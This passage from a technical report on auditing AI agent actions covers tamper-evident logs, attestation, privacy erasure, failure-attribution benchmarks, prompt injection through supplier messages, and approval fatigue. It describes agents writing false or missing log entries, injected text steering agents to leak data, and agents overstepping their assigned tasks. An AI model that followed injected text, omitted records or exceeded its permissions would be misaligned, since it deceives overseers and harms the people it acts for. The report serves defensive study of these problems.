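The party that runs the register matters as much as the method. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the same operator controls an append-only log and the system it covers, people still have to trust that operator. A register run by the company would therefore do little to persuade the supplier. An independent operator could also fail or cheat, so Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using several registers and comparing them where that risk matters.

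Bindschaedler and colleagues compare transparency logs with three other ways to lock in a log's contents: sending out a signed summary, using a timestamping authority, and publishing the latest root on a public blockchain. They argue that only the blockchain works without prior agreement on whom to trust. In their test, it exposed all ten attempts to present a second version of the log, which the log alone could not reveal.

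The company and its supplier have a contract, so they have less need for a blockchain. They could name a timestamping service in the contract, or the company could send the supplier its latest hash with every order. Even with a blockchain, the supplier would have to know which account belongs to the company and get the records from somewhere else, because the blockchain would hold only the root.

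An entry is vulnerable until someone outside the company has a hash that covers it. If the agents write one entry per second and the company publishes a root every 100 entries, an entry can wait up to 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and assumed the fees and exchange rate. A purchasing agent that writes a few entries a day might not fill a batch before the Friday deadline, so the company should publish at fixed times instead.

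### Authentic records of false or missing events

Suppose the sub-agent orders parts for €7,200 and its software immediately records €4,900. The company can chain, sign and register that entry within a second. Every check will succeed, because nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness, the software that runs tools for a model and writes the log. They made the harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

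Gaps also occur without bad intent. In the same research, the unmodified SWE-agent harness sometimes rejected a model's reply, for example because it contained several tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. PunkGo omits rejected actions by design, so if it had blocked a first attempt to order the parts, that attempt would not be in its log.

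Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better protection of the log cannot solve this. Suppose the company claims that every order its agents placed that week was within the limit. In one possible week, the agents placed only the orders in the log, all within the limit. In another, they also placed an order for €7,200 that they never logged. The log, its signatures and its receipts are identical in both weeks.

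An auditor who sees only this evidence must reach the same conclusion in both cases. It would be wrong to reject the claim in the first week and wrong to accept it in the second, so the auditor can only call it undecidable. The proof assumes that the company can leave out entries and that no independent record would reveal the extra order.

The claim that the agents placed no order above the limit is much easier to disprove than to support, because one authenticated order of that kind is enough to disprove it. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any order above the limit. An ordering system could provide that record if every order has to pass through it and the team that runs the agents doesn't control it.

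In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The gateway record shows that the log is missing an email, but not who sent it, because the account does not identify the sender.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind, which their test environment kept outside the harness. They compared it with the harness's log to find entries that appeared in only one of them. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. This is good evidence for keeping two records, but the researchers controlled the environment and could observe all traffic between the harness and the model. A company often cannot observe what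 happens inside another firm's service.

### Checking the software behind the record

Attestation provides signed evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it made a record. In a typical hardware-based scheme:

1. A protected part of the computer hashes the software and its settings.
2. It signs the hashes with a key that ordinary programs cannot read.
3. A verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved version and signs the result.
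4. The recorder attaches that result, or a reference to it, to the record.

Attestation would help show that the company's approved recorder wrote the order entry, while a receipt would help show that the entry existed on Thursday afternoon. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a record to have both, and say that the absence of attestation evidence is worth recording.

Attesting the recorder could also make omissions harder. If the ordering system accepts requests only through a gateway, and the supplier can verify that the gateway runs unmodified recording software, the company cannot simply switch recording off. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work, but warn that a stolen attestation key or a route around the gateway would still defeat the protection.

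Attesting the agent can reveal changes that leave its identity intact. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, an attacker replaced an agent's model but kept its key and certificate. Attestation raised the share of these attacks that the system stopped from 0% to 100%. For attacks that changed the system prompt, the share rose from 27% to 100%.

These checks were much weaker than hardware attestation. They ran in the same program as the agents, and the tool check compared module and function names instead of hashing the code. They also covered only the first agent a request reached, so in a similar set-up the purchasing agent might pass the check while a modified sub-agent went unchecked.

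Attestation could help the company rule out that somebody had changed the agent on Wednesday. But even strong attestation would not show that the €7,200 order was proper, because an approved model with an approved prompt can make a mistake or follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's message.

### What the protection costs

Three groups have measured how long their systems take to check or record an action:

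| System | Median time | Slower cases | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 8.3 ms per tool call | 95% within 14.7 ms, 99% within 23.1 ms | 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation |
| PunkGo | 0.7 ms for reading, about 1.3 ms for other actions | 95% within 0.9 ms for reading and 1.8 ms for other actions | 200 runs per type of action on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-14700K and 64 GB of memory |
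| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.048 ms per entry | 99% within 30 ms | 10,000 synthetic entries in each of 30 runs on an Apple M-series computer with 16 GB of memory |

The figures measure different work, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The time for Aegis includes extracting the data, a network round trip, a scan for attacks and the policy check, so it does not show how long hashing and signing take on their own. PunkGo's time covers everything from the permission check to saving the entry. The Agent Flight Recorder only records. Its slowest cases occur when it signs a batch for the blockchain, and their times exclude sending the batch.

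In the Agent Flight Recorder test, unprotected logging took 0.020 ms per entry, so the full system added less than 0.03 ms. It increased storage from 272 to 512 bytes per entry, so a million entries take about half a gigabyte. Both increases are negligible for a purchasing agent whose model takes seconds to respond.

Generating proofs can become impractical as a log grows. PunkGo processed about 400 actions per second, but it took 19 ms to generate a proof from 10,000 entries because it loaded every hash first. Zhang tried a log of 100,000 entries and found the test impractical, so this version of PunkGo could not realistically produce a proof from a million entries, even though the proof itself would be small. Zhang says loading only the necessary hashes would fix the problem.

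### What the records reveal

Evidence that helps an investigator can also expose the people and businesses it describes. The employee might tell the agent that the parts are urgent because a colleague is in hospital, which would put health information in a purchasing log. If the supplier saw the permission record while negotiating a price, it would learn that the company was willing to spend €5,000.

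Flanagan raised the risk that identifiers for agents will let services link one person's activities, and shared identifiers add to that risk. If the label "errand-311" reaches the supplier, the payment provider and a courier, they can combine their records of the same errand. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the delegation chain and the links between records reveal who took part and roughly how large the task was. Similar tracing data already help companies profile accounts and help attackers study their targets.

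The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when such records concern identifiable people. Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose. It also bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A vague expectation that the data might help in a future audit is a weak reason to store every message.

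The company has a better justification if it lists the fields needed to check each rule. To check the spending limit, it needs the amounts, the times and any approvals, but not the reason for the colleague's absence. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that the independent second record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention.

A model's reasoning text is harder to handle because it can contain almost anything from the conversation. Kühlewind and Birkholz include it in the record, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, citing privacy, intellectual property, providers' contracts and differences between models. As a compromise, the company could encrypt the text separately and delete it sooner than the order and the permission.

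### Erasing data without breaking the log

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when the data are no longer needed for their original purpose. The exceptions include data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend legal claims. The colleague would have a good case for removing the remark about the hospital, but the employee would have a weaker one for erasing the permission during a dispute over the €7,200.

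Zhang suggests that logging duties such as those in the AI Act may override a request for erasure. The Act would not protect the records of an ordinary purchasing agent, because it does not require the company to log the agent's actions.

If the company deletes the remark from entry 1, the entry's hash changes and the chain fails, as it would after tampering. To avoid this, the company can store the message elsewhere and put only its hash in the log, so that it can delete the message without changing the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz require future record formats to allow this, especially for conversations that the company registers with a transparency log, where more people may see them.

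A hash does not always hide the data behind it. Suppose an outsider has the hash of an order and knows everything in the record except the amount. There are only a million possible amounts in cents up to €10,000, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within seconds to find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the record. Otherwise, the hash left after the record is deleted may still count as personal data if someone can connect it to a person.

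Another way to erase data is to encrypt it and later destroy the only key, which makes it unreadable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent authorisation system that clears the encrypted content of old entries and records the removal as a new entry. The chain still verifies because it covers hashes of the unencrypted content. Those hashes remain after the content is cleared, so someone might still be able to test guesses against them. Zhang would hash the encrypted text instead, which avoids this weakness, but has not yet built the feature.

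The company also has to destroy the right key. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a master secret generates a key for each batch, and the batch key generates a key for each entry. If the company deletes an entry's key but keeps the batch key, it can generate the entry's key again. Likewise, it can regenerate a deleted batch key if it keeps the master secret. Independent random keys for each person would make erasure simpler, but the company would have to manage more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to someone.

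### Limiting who can read and connect the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when the services do not need to match records with each other. The supplier might see the errand as "K82" and the payment provider as "P19", while the company keeps the table linking both to errand-311. The company can also replace the list of agents with a single code before a request leaves its systems.

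This makes casual tracking harder, but a payment of €7,200 one minute after an order for the same amount is still easy to match. It also gives the company control over part of the evidence. If the company loses or withholds the table, an investigator may not be able to connect the two outside records reliably. The contract could require the company to give a copy of the table to an independent party.

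Another option is to encrypt the sensitive parts of a record so that only a named auditor can read them. The supplier could then hold the record without seeing the €5,000 limit, and the auditor could decrypt those parts in a dispute. The parties have to choose the auditor before the dispute begins, and an auditor who loses the key can no longer read the evidence. Encryption does not hide that an interaction took place, since a receipt from a transparency log reveals that something happened at a certain time, even if the company registered only a hash. Registering one root hash for a whole batch of orders reveals less than registering each order.

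Bindschaedler and colleagues let the company disclose the keys to selected entries, so that an auditor could read three entries out of a thousand and verify that they belong to the log. However, a court or regulator that obtained the batch key could read every entry in the batch. Even if all three entries are genuine, the company may have withheld a fourth that contains the approval or refusal that decides the case. The auditor therefore needs the right to choose which entries to open.

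## Tracing an action back after something has gone wrong

On Monday 14 December, the company asks an investigator to explain the €7,200 order. Reading forward from the employee's request would mean following every catalogue search and abandoned quote. It is usually quicker to start with the order and work backwards, because the investigator then needs only the parties and permissions on which the order depended:

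1. Establish the effect at the service that received the request. The ordering system and the supplier should agree on the order number, the amount and the time, which was 14:20 UTC on Thursday. The sub-agent's own account can wait, because it may be wrong.
2. Verify the integrity of each record, using its hashes, signatures and outside receipts, and note which entries have no such protection.
3. Identify the credential that the ordering system accepted. A name in a log is only a label, whereas the token ties the order to the program that presented it. If several programs share a service account, the trail ends here.
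4. Follow the delegation chain upwards, from the sub-agent to the purchasing agent, the employee and the company. Where possible, confirm each handover in two places, such as the purchasing agent's log and the authorisation server's.
5. Rebuild the permissions in force at 14:20 on Thursday. Start with Monday's grant and apply each later change, expiry or cancellation in order, stopping at the time of the order.
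6. Compare those permissions with the order, one rule at a time. The spending limit covers the whole errand, so this step also requires any earlier orders.
7. State whether the order complied with each rule, violated it, or left the question undecidable, and say which missing record would settle it.

The fifth step depends on accurate clocks. If one system recorded a manager raising the limit at 14:19, and another system's clock was two minutes fast, the investigator may not be able to tell whether the approval or the order came first.

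The fourth step gets harder when the chain leaves the company, because the company then loses what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "unilateral reach". The investigator can demand logs from the company's own IT department, but if an outside firm ran the sub-agent, the company would need a contractual right to see that firm's logs, preferably one agreed before the dispute.

### One order, three sets of records

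Suppose the company's rules let a manager raise the limit to as much as €10,000 through the authorisation server, but only before the order. The three cases below differ only in the evidence about permissions. In each, the amount and time of the order are certain, the token belonged to the sub-agent, there were no earlier orders, and the surviving records pass their integrity checks.

| | Limit exceeded | Increase approved | Undecidable |
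|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server's log | Complete, with a single grant of €5,000 | €5,000 on Monday, raised to €7,200 at 15:40 on Wednesday | €5,000 on Monday, then a gap from noon on Wednesday to noon on Thursday |
| Manager's approval | None | Signed, for this supplier, these parts and €7,200, with an outside receipt from Wednesday | A chat message on Wednesday: "Fine, go ahead" |
| Sub-agent's token | Limit of €5,000 | Limit of €7,200 | Only its identifier survives |
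| Did the order meet the deadline? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it meet the spending limit? | No | Yes | Undecidable |

The finding that the order exceeded the limit is only as reliable as the server's log. If the server has to write a numbered entry before it can change any limit, and no number is missing, the lack of an entry for an increase is strong evidence that nobody raised the limit. The investigator can then conclude that the sub-agent broke the limit while acting under the employee's permission. The ordering system was also at fault, because it accepted an order that the token did not cover.

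When a manager has approved an increase, an investigator who reads only the employee's request will wrongly find a violation. The investigator still has to confirm that the manager had the power to approve the increase, that the approval covered this order, and that no agent could have used the manager's login. The approval also changes the attribution, because the manager authorised the extra €2,200, although the employee authorised the errand itself.

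In the undecidable case, the manager's message gives no amount and could refer to the original errand. The gap in the server's log covers both when that message was sent and when the sub-agent received its token on Thursday morning. The purchasing agent's own log shows the handover but not the limit. The investigator therefore knows which agent placed the order and on whose errand, but not how much that agent was allowed to spend.

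A fair finding would be that the order met the deadline, but that no surviving record gives the spending limit at 14:20 on Thursday. It would be wrong to conclude that nobody approved the increase. A backup of the server's log, or a full copy of the token if the ordering system kept one elsewhere, might settle the question. The manager can explain the message, but that explanation would be a new statement made after the dispute began. Contract and law determine who bears the loss if the evidence remains insufficient.

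### When only the text survives

Sometimes there is no log to search. People copy agents' output into emails and reports, which separates the text from the records of how the agents produced it. Suppose the company has lost its logs, but the supplier still has a long message that both agents helped to write about the order. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part.

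A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Implicit execution tracing works as follows:

1. Each agent has its own secret key, which determines a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases in the scores.
2. Before the model chooses a token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding text. It applies the pattern to the scores and then reverses the shuffle. The agent now slightly favours certain tokens, and the favoured tokens change with the context.
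3. The auditor has a registry of the agents' keys. For each token in the text, the auditor calculates how well it fits each agent's pattern.
4. The auditor averages these values over a stretch of text and looks for the points where a different agent becomes the best match.

If x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the pattern of agent a, the average over w tokens starting at token t is:

f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) / w

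A single token is weak evidence, because any agent might have chosen it. Over many tokens, the values average about zero for the wrong agents but stay positive for the agent that wrote the text. Nian, Cao and colleagues used 64 tokens at a time because shorter stretches were noisier and longer ones blurred the boundaries between agents.

The researchers tested the method on conversations among four, five or six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 conversations for each combination. It assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Two language models that guessed which agent wrote unmarked text scored only 19% to 32%. The fairest comparison is with two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key. The better of the two came within 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points of the new method in every arrangement, so most of the benefit comes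 from marking the text at all.

Another experiment used transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent had caused the failure. With the agents' names removed, a language model using the hidden signal from implicit execution tracing identified the agent at fault in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on which of three methods it used to search the transcript. These figures are not comparable with the accuracy of over 80% for authorship, because finding the agent at fault is a different and harder task. Even with the original names and no hidden signal, the same three methods succeeded in only 35% to 54% of cases. With neither names nor a signal, they succeeded in 0% to 4.17% of cases, which is expected because nothing in the transcript identified the agents.

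For the €7,200 order, the hidden signal might show that the sub-agent wrote the paragraph accepting the price. It could not show that the sub-agent placed the order, which might be just a product code and an amount, far fewer than 64 tokens. It also could not show when the text was written, what the spending limit was, or whether a manager had raised that limit.

The method also requires every agent to cooperate from the start. Replacing 10% of the text segments with unmarked text reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, even though the researchers gave the detector the correct boundaries. They did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Forgery is a serious concern because the registry contains the keys that agents use to mark their text, so anyone who obtains the registry could imitate an agent. The public key for a digital signature does not allow this.

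*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that ordinary watermarks can at best prove which model produced a text, not which account operated the agent. It adds that an operator can destroy many of these watermarks by having a second model paraphrase the text. A separate key for each agent narrows the search to that agent, but the company would still need a record of whom the agent was acting for.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

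Even with complete logs, finding that the order exceeded the limit does not explain why the sub-agent placed it. The purchasing agent may have left the limit out of its message, or the sub-agent may have ignored it. Researchers have tried to automate this part of an investigation, calling the task "automated failure attribution".

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this work by introducing Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, annotators marked the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

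Zhang and colleagues had a language model search a transcript for the error in three ways: reading everything at once, checking one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain it. Their best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but the exact step in only 14.2%.

Newer models do much better without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and 35.7% of the longer ones, which average 29. That would be about 47% overall, given the benchmark's mix of short and long runs.

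The best results on the full benchmark come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which first links each step to the later steps that use its output. A language model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what happened to those errors later, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16. The error became visible at step 19, when the count came out as five instead of six, and DeFA correctly traced it to step 16.

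Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods, using the same three language models for each. With one of them, GLM-5.2, DeFA found the agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%, compared with 63.6% and 43.5% for the best competing results.

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run and inserted one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark for training, they kept a run only if the error changed the outcome from success to failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known rather than inferred. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%. It found the agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs where that question applied.

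That improvement is due more to the benchmark than to DeFA. When GLM-5.2 simply read the whole transcript at once, it found the exact step in 17.9% of Who&When runs and 69.7% of Who&When Pro runs. An error inserted into a successful run, as in Who&When Pro, is evidently easier to find than one an agent makes in the course of its work, which is the kind the company has to find.

| Test | Runs | Right agent | Exact step |
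|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | Who&When, shorter runs | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | Who&When, longer runs | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all 184 runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% (of 89 runs) | 80.3% |

An investigation can also start from a user's complaint. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed *SIRCA* to work backwards from objections such as "I said no more than €5,000". They tested it on 50 telecommunications runs that included real complaints and sometimes had several root causes. SIRCA found at least one root cause in 47.3% of the runs, but on average only 19.6% of the steps it selected were root causes, so an investigator would have to rule out about four steps for every root cause found.

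### Better logs and disputed answers

Failures in the Who&When dataset are hard to attribute partly because the transcripts contain only what the agents produced, not the instructions and data they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, along with the inputs, tool results and configuration.

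With these full records, an AI agent that could search the files found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configuration, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the agent also rerun the system from a suspected step raised the exact-step figure only from 30.3% to 33.3%, so better records helped far more than the ability to rerun the system.

All these scores measure agreement with human annotators, who sometimes disagree with each other. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured the annotators' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for conversational tasks averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120.

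The answer also depends on how the responsible step is defined. Suppose the purchasing agent left the limit out of its message, the sub-agent ordered €7,200 of parts, and the ordering system failed to compare the amount with the token. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is the purchasing agent's message. Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the moment when failure became inevitable. If a later component had the job of catching the error, they attribute the failure to that component, which here is the ordering system. The same complete record supports both answers, so the company should decide which definition it is using before it acts on either. Neither definition covers shared responsibility when an order has several contributing causes.

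In this research, the "responsible agent" is the component that made the mistake. DeFA could identify the sub-agent without establishing who authorised its task. Such tools identify the exact step in about half of realistic failures, so they are useful for deciding which part of a long log to read first, but their output is not sufficient evidence of fault.

### Testing the explanation by running it again

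Reading a transcript also doesn't by itself show whether something recorded before a failure caused it or merely preceded it, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. To find out, they would restore the system to an intermediate state, change only the suspected cause and let the same agent continue. One such test would compare runs with and without the spending limit in the purchasing agent's message.

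That test is valid only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random, then restored each one and continued it with a fixed set of actions and no language model. Each restored snapshot had the same hash as the original state, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

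The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, so the tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Five copies of the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also saved the generator's position, all 24 states matched the original run. The correction did not change the task's final result, and the experiment does not show how much such differences would affect an agent driven by a language model.

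Before relying on its comparison of runs with and without the limit, the company should therefore run a set of ordinary errands both live and from restored snapshots. It should check that the agents exceed their limits about equally often in both.

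## When the authorising person did not choose the action

The €7,200 order broke a rule, so an investigator has a violation to find. Suppose instead the order had been for €4,800, the right sub-agent had placed it with a valid token, and the company had received a pallet of parts nobody needed. Every record would be genuine, and the delegation chain would correctly lead to the employee. But the employee did not choose those parts, and the chain would not show who or what did.

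### Someone else's text steers the agent

The supplier's message may have contained text that steered the sub-agent towards the pallet. This is called prompt injection, when an agent treats text from an outsider as an instruction. The action record would correctly list the sub-agent as the actor, the employee as the person it acted for, and a permission of up to €5,000. An investigator who followed the chain upwards could still blame the wrong party, because the chain includes only those who passed on permission, which the supplier did not.

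Norm Hardy described an older version of this problem in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*. His deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. According to University of Texas lecture slides of the same name, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users lacked. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. When a user chose the billing file, the operating system checked only whether the compiler had access to it. It did, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

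Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that let it write to certain files, and had no way to keep the two apart. A log would have shown a trusted program changing a file it was allowed to change.

A programmer can repair a compiler because the file name arrives separately and the compiler can check it against the user's own rights. A language model receives the employee's request and the supplier's message as one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says this technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data, and suggests treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's David C, who advises developers to reduce the risk and its impact rather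 than hope for a complete fix.

Some agents now resist these attacks well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each on software available in July. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models using Anthropic's automated review, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using OpenAI's. Anthropic develops the Claude models and published these figures to promote its review feature. Even a very low average success rate would not let an investigator rule out injection in a particular case.

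To recognise an injection afterwards, the company has to know where the order's contents came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents relied on, gives the example of a log in which an agent reads a web page and later sends an email. A flat list of events does not show whether the recipient, subject or text came from the page, the user or the model's reasoning. For the pallet order, an investigator would want to know where the part number, quantity and delivery address came from.

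Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a monitor that tracks such origins. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a check of that step alone finds nothing wrong. The monitor instead gives each new file the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it:

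L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

Here z′ is the new file, z₁ to z_k are the inputs, and L is the set of sources an item descends from. The auditor's file therefore descends from the raw rows, whatever its name, and the monitor can check this against the user's restriction. If the ancestry is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed". In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 points where an action would have broken the user's rules. Using it to block actions reduced one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

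The rule deliberately includes too much. The sub-agent reads supplier messages before every purchase, so every order, even a good one, would descend from a supplier's text. *AttriGuard* (2026) therefore looks for the cause of each tool call. It argues that in legitimate work the user's instruction is the main cause, and outside text mostly supplies evidence and details. It classifies a call as driven by outside text if that text had more influence than the user's task warrants. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent only to read an email about a project, and the agent sent private address data to an outsider. Its causal analysis identified the email's text, not the user's request, as the decisive event.

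It is difficult to say how much influence a task warrants. A supplier's message that the small boxes are out of stock also changes the order, and the employee may well want it to. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. A vague request such as "buy the parts we need this week" makes the distinction harder, because most of the choice then depends on what the agent reads. Finding the sentence that decided the order also does not identify who wrote it, since someone may have tampered with the supplier's catalogue without the supplier's knowledge.

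### Approval without review

A manager who had to approve every order might notice the pallet. But the log can prove only that the manager clicked "approve", not that they considered the order.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show whether they review the requests carefully, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to permission requests.

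An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval. However, the decline fits earlier research that found people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

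Developers describe themselves similarly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 cases, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

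More informative requests help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave four groups increasingly detailed screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
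| Also the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the simplest screen. They had only 12 decisions to make, so someone who faces dozens a day may do worse.

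IMDA recommends monitoring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and very fast responses can mean that people are approving actions without checking them, although a reliable agent also produces few rejections. The company could measure attention more directly by occasionally inserting a fake request that a careful manager should refuse, as in Anthropic's experiment.

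Another remedy is to have software review the actions. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. A tester caught six of the 116 it missed, and the other 110 got past both. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users may have little or no control over it. Automated review also changes the attribution. If a classifier approved the pallet order, the record should name the classifier and its version as the approver, because no person saw the order.

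When a person does approve, the company could record how long the request was open and how many others came before it that day. If a manager approves an order after one second, and it is the sixtieth that day, the approval is still evidence that the manager permitted the order, but only weak evidence that the manager made a decision about it.

### Permission for something nobody foresaw

The company may not have required anyone to approve the order. Perhaps in March the employee's predecessor gave the agent standing permission to buy "supplies" from this supplier for up to €5,000 a time. In December the supplier adds maintenance contracts to its catalogue, and the agent buys one. The permission arguably covers the contract, and the records correctly trace the purchase to the predecessor, who never considered such a purchase and has since left the company.

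Broad permissions are common. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules permitted practically any command. A permission can also be broader than it looks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run an installation script may look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

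The obvious remedy is to make permissions narrow and temporary. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. The agent needs a new credential for each monthly run, and the credential specifies which employees' records it may read and the most it may transfer. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, approval to edit files lapses at the end of a session. Approval for a type of command can last longer, but the system can prompt for approval again if a later command looks riskier. With monthly renewal, the predecessor's permission would have lapsed in April.

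However, shorter permissions mean more requests, and so more approvals that nobody reads carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how hard this problem is to avoid. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those a model referred to them. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

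The people who set rules blocked 39.6% of the excess actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on every action and 53.9% in the group that had a model's help. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the excess actions that the system referred to them. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and an "allow" rule permitted the other 15.

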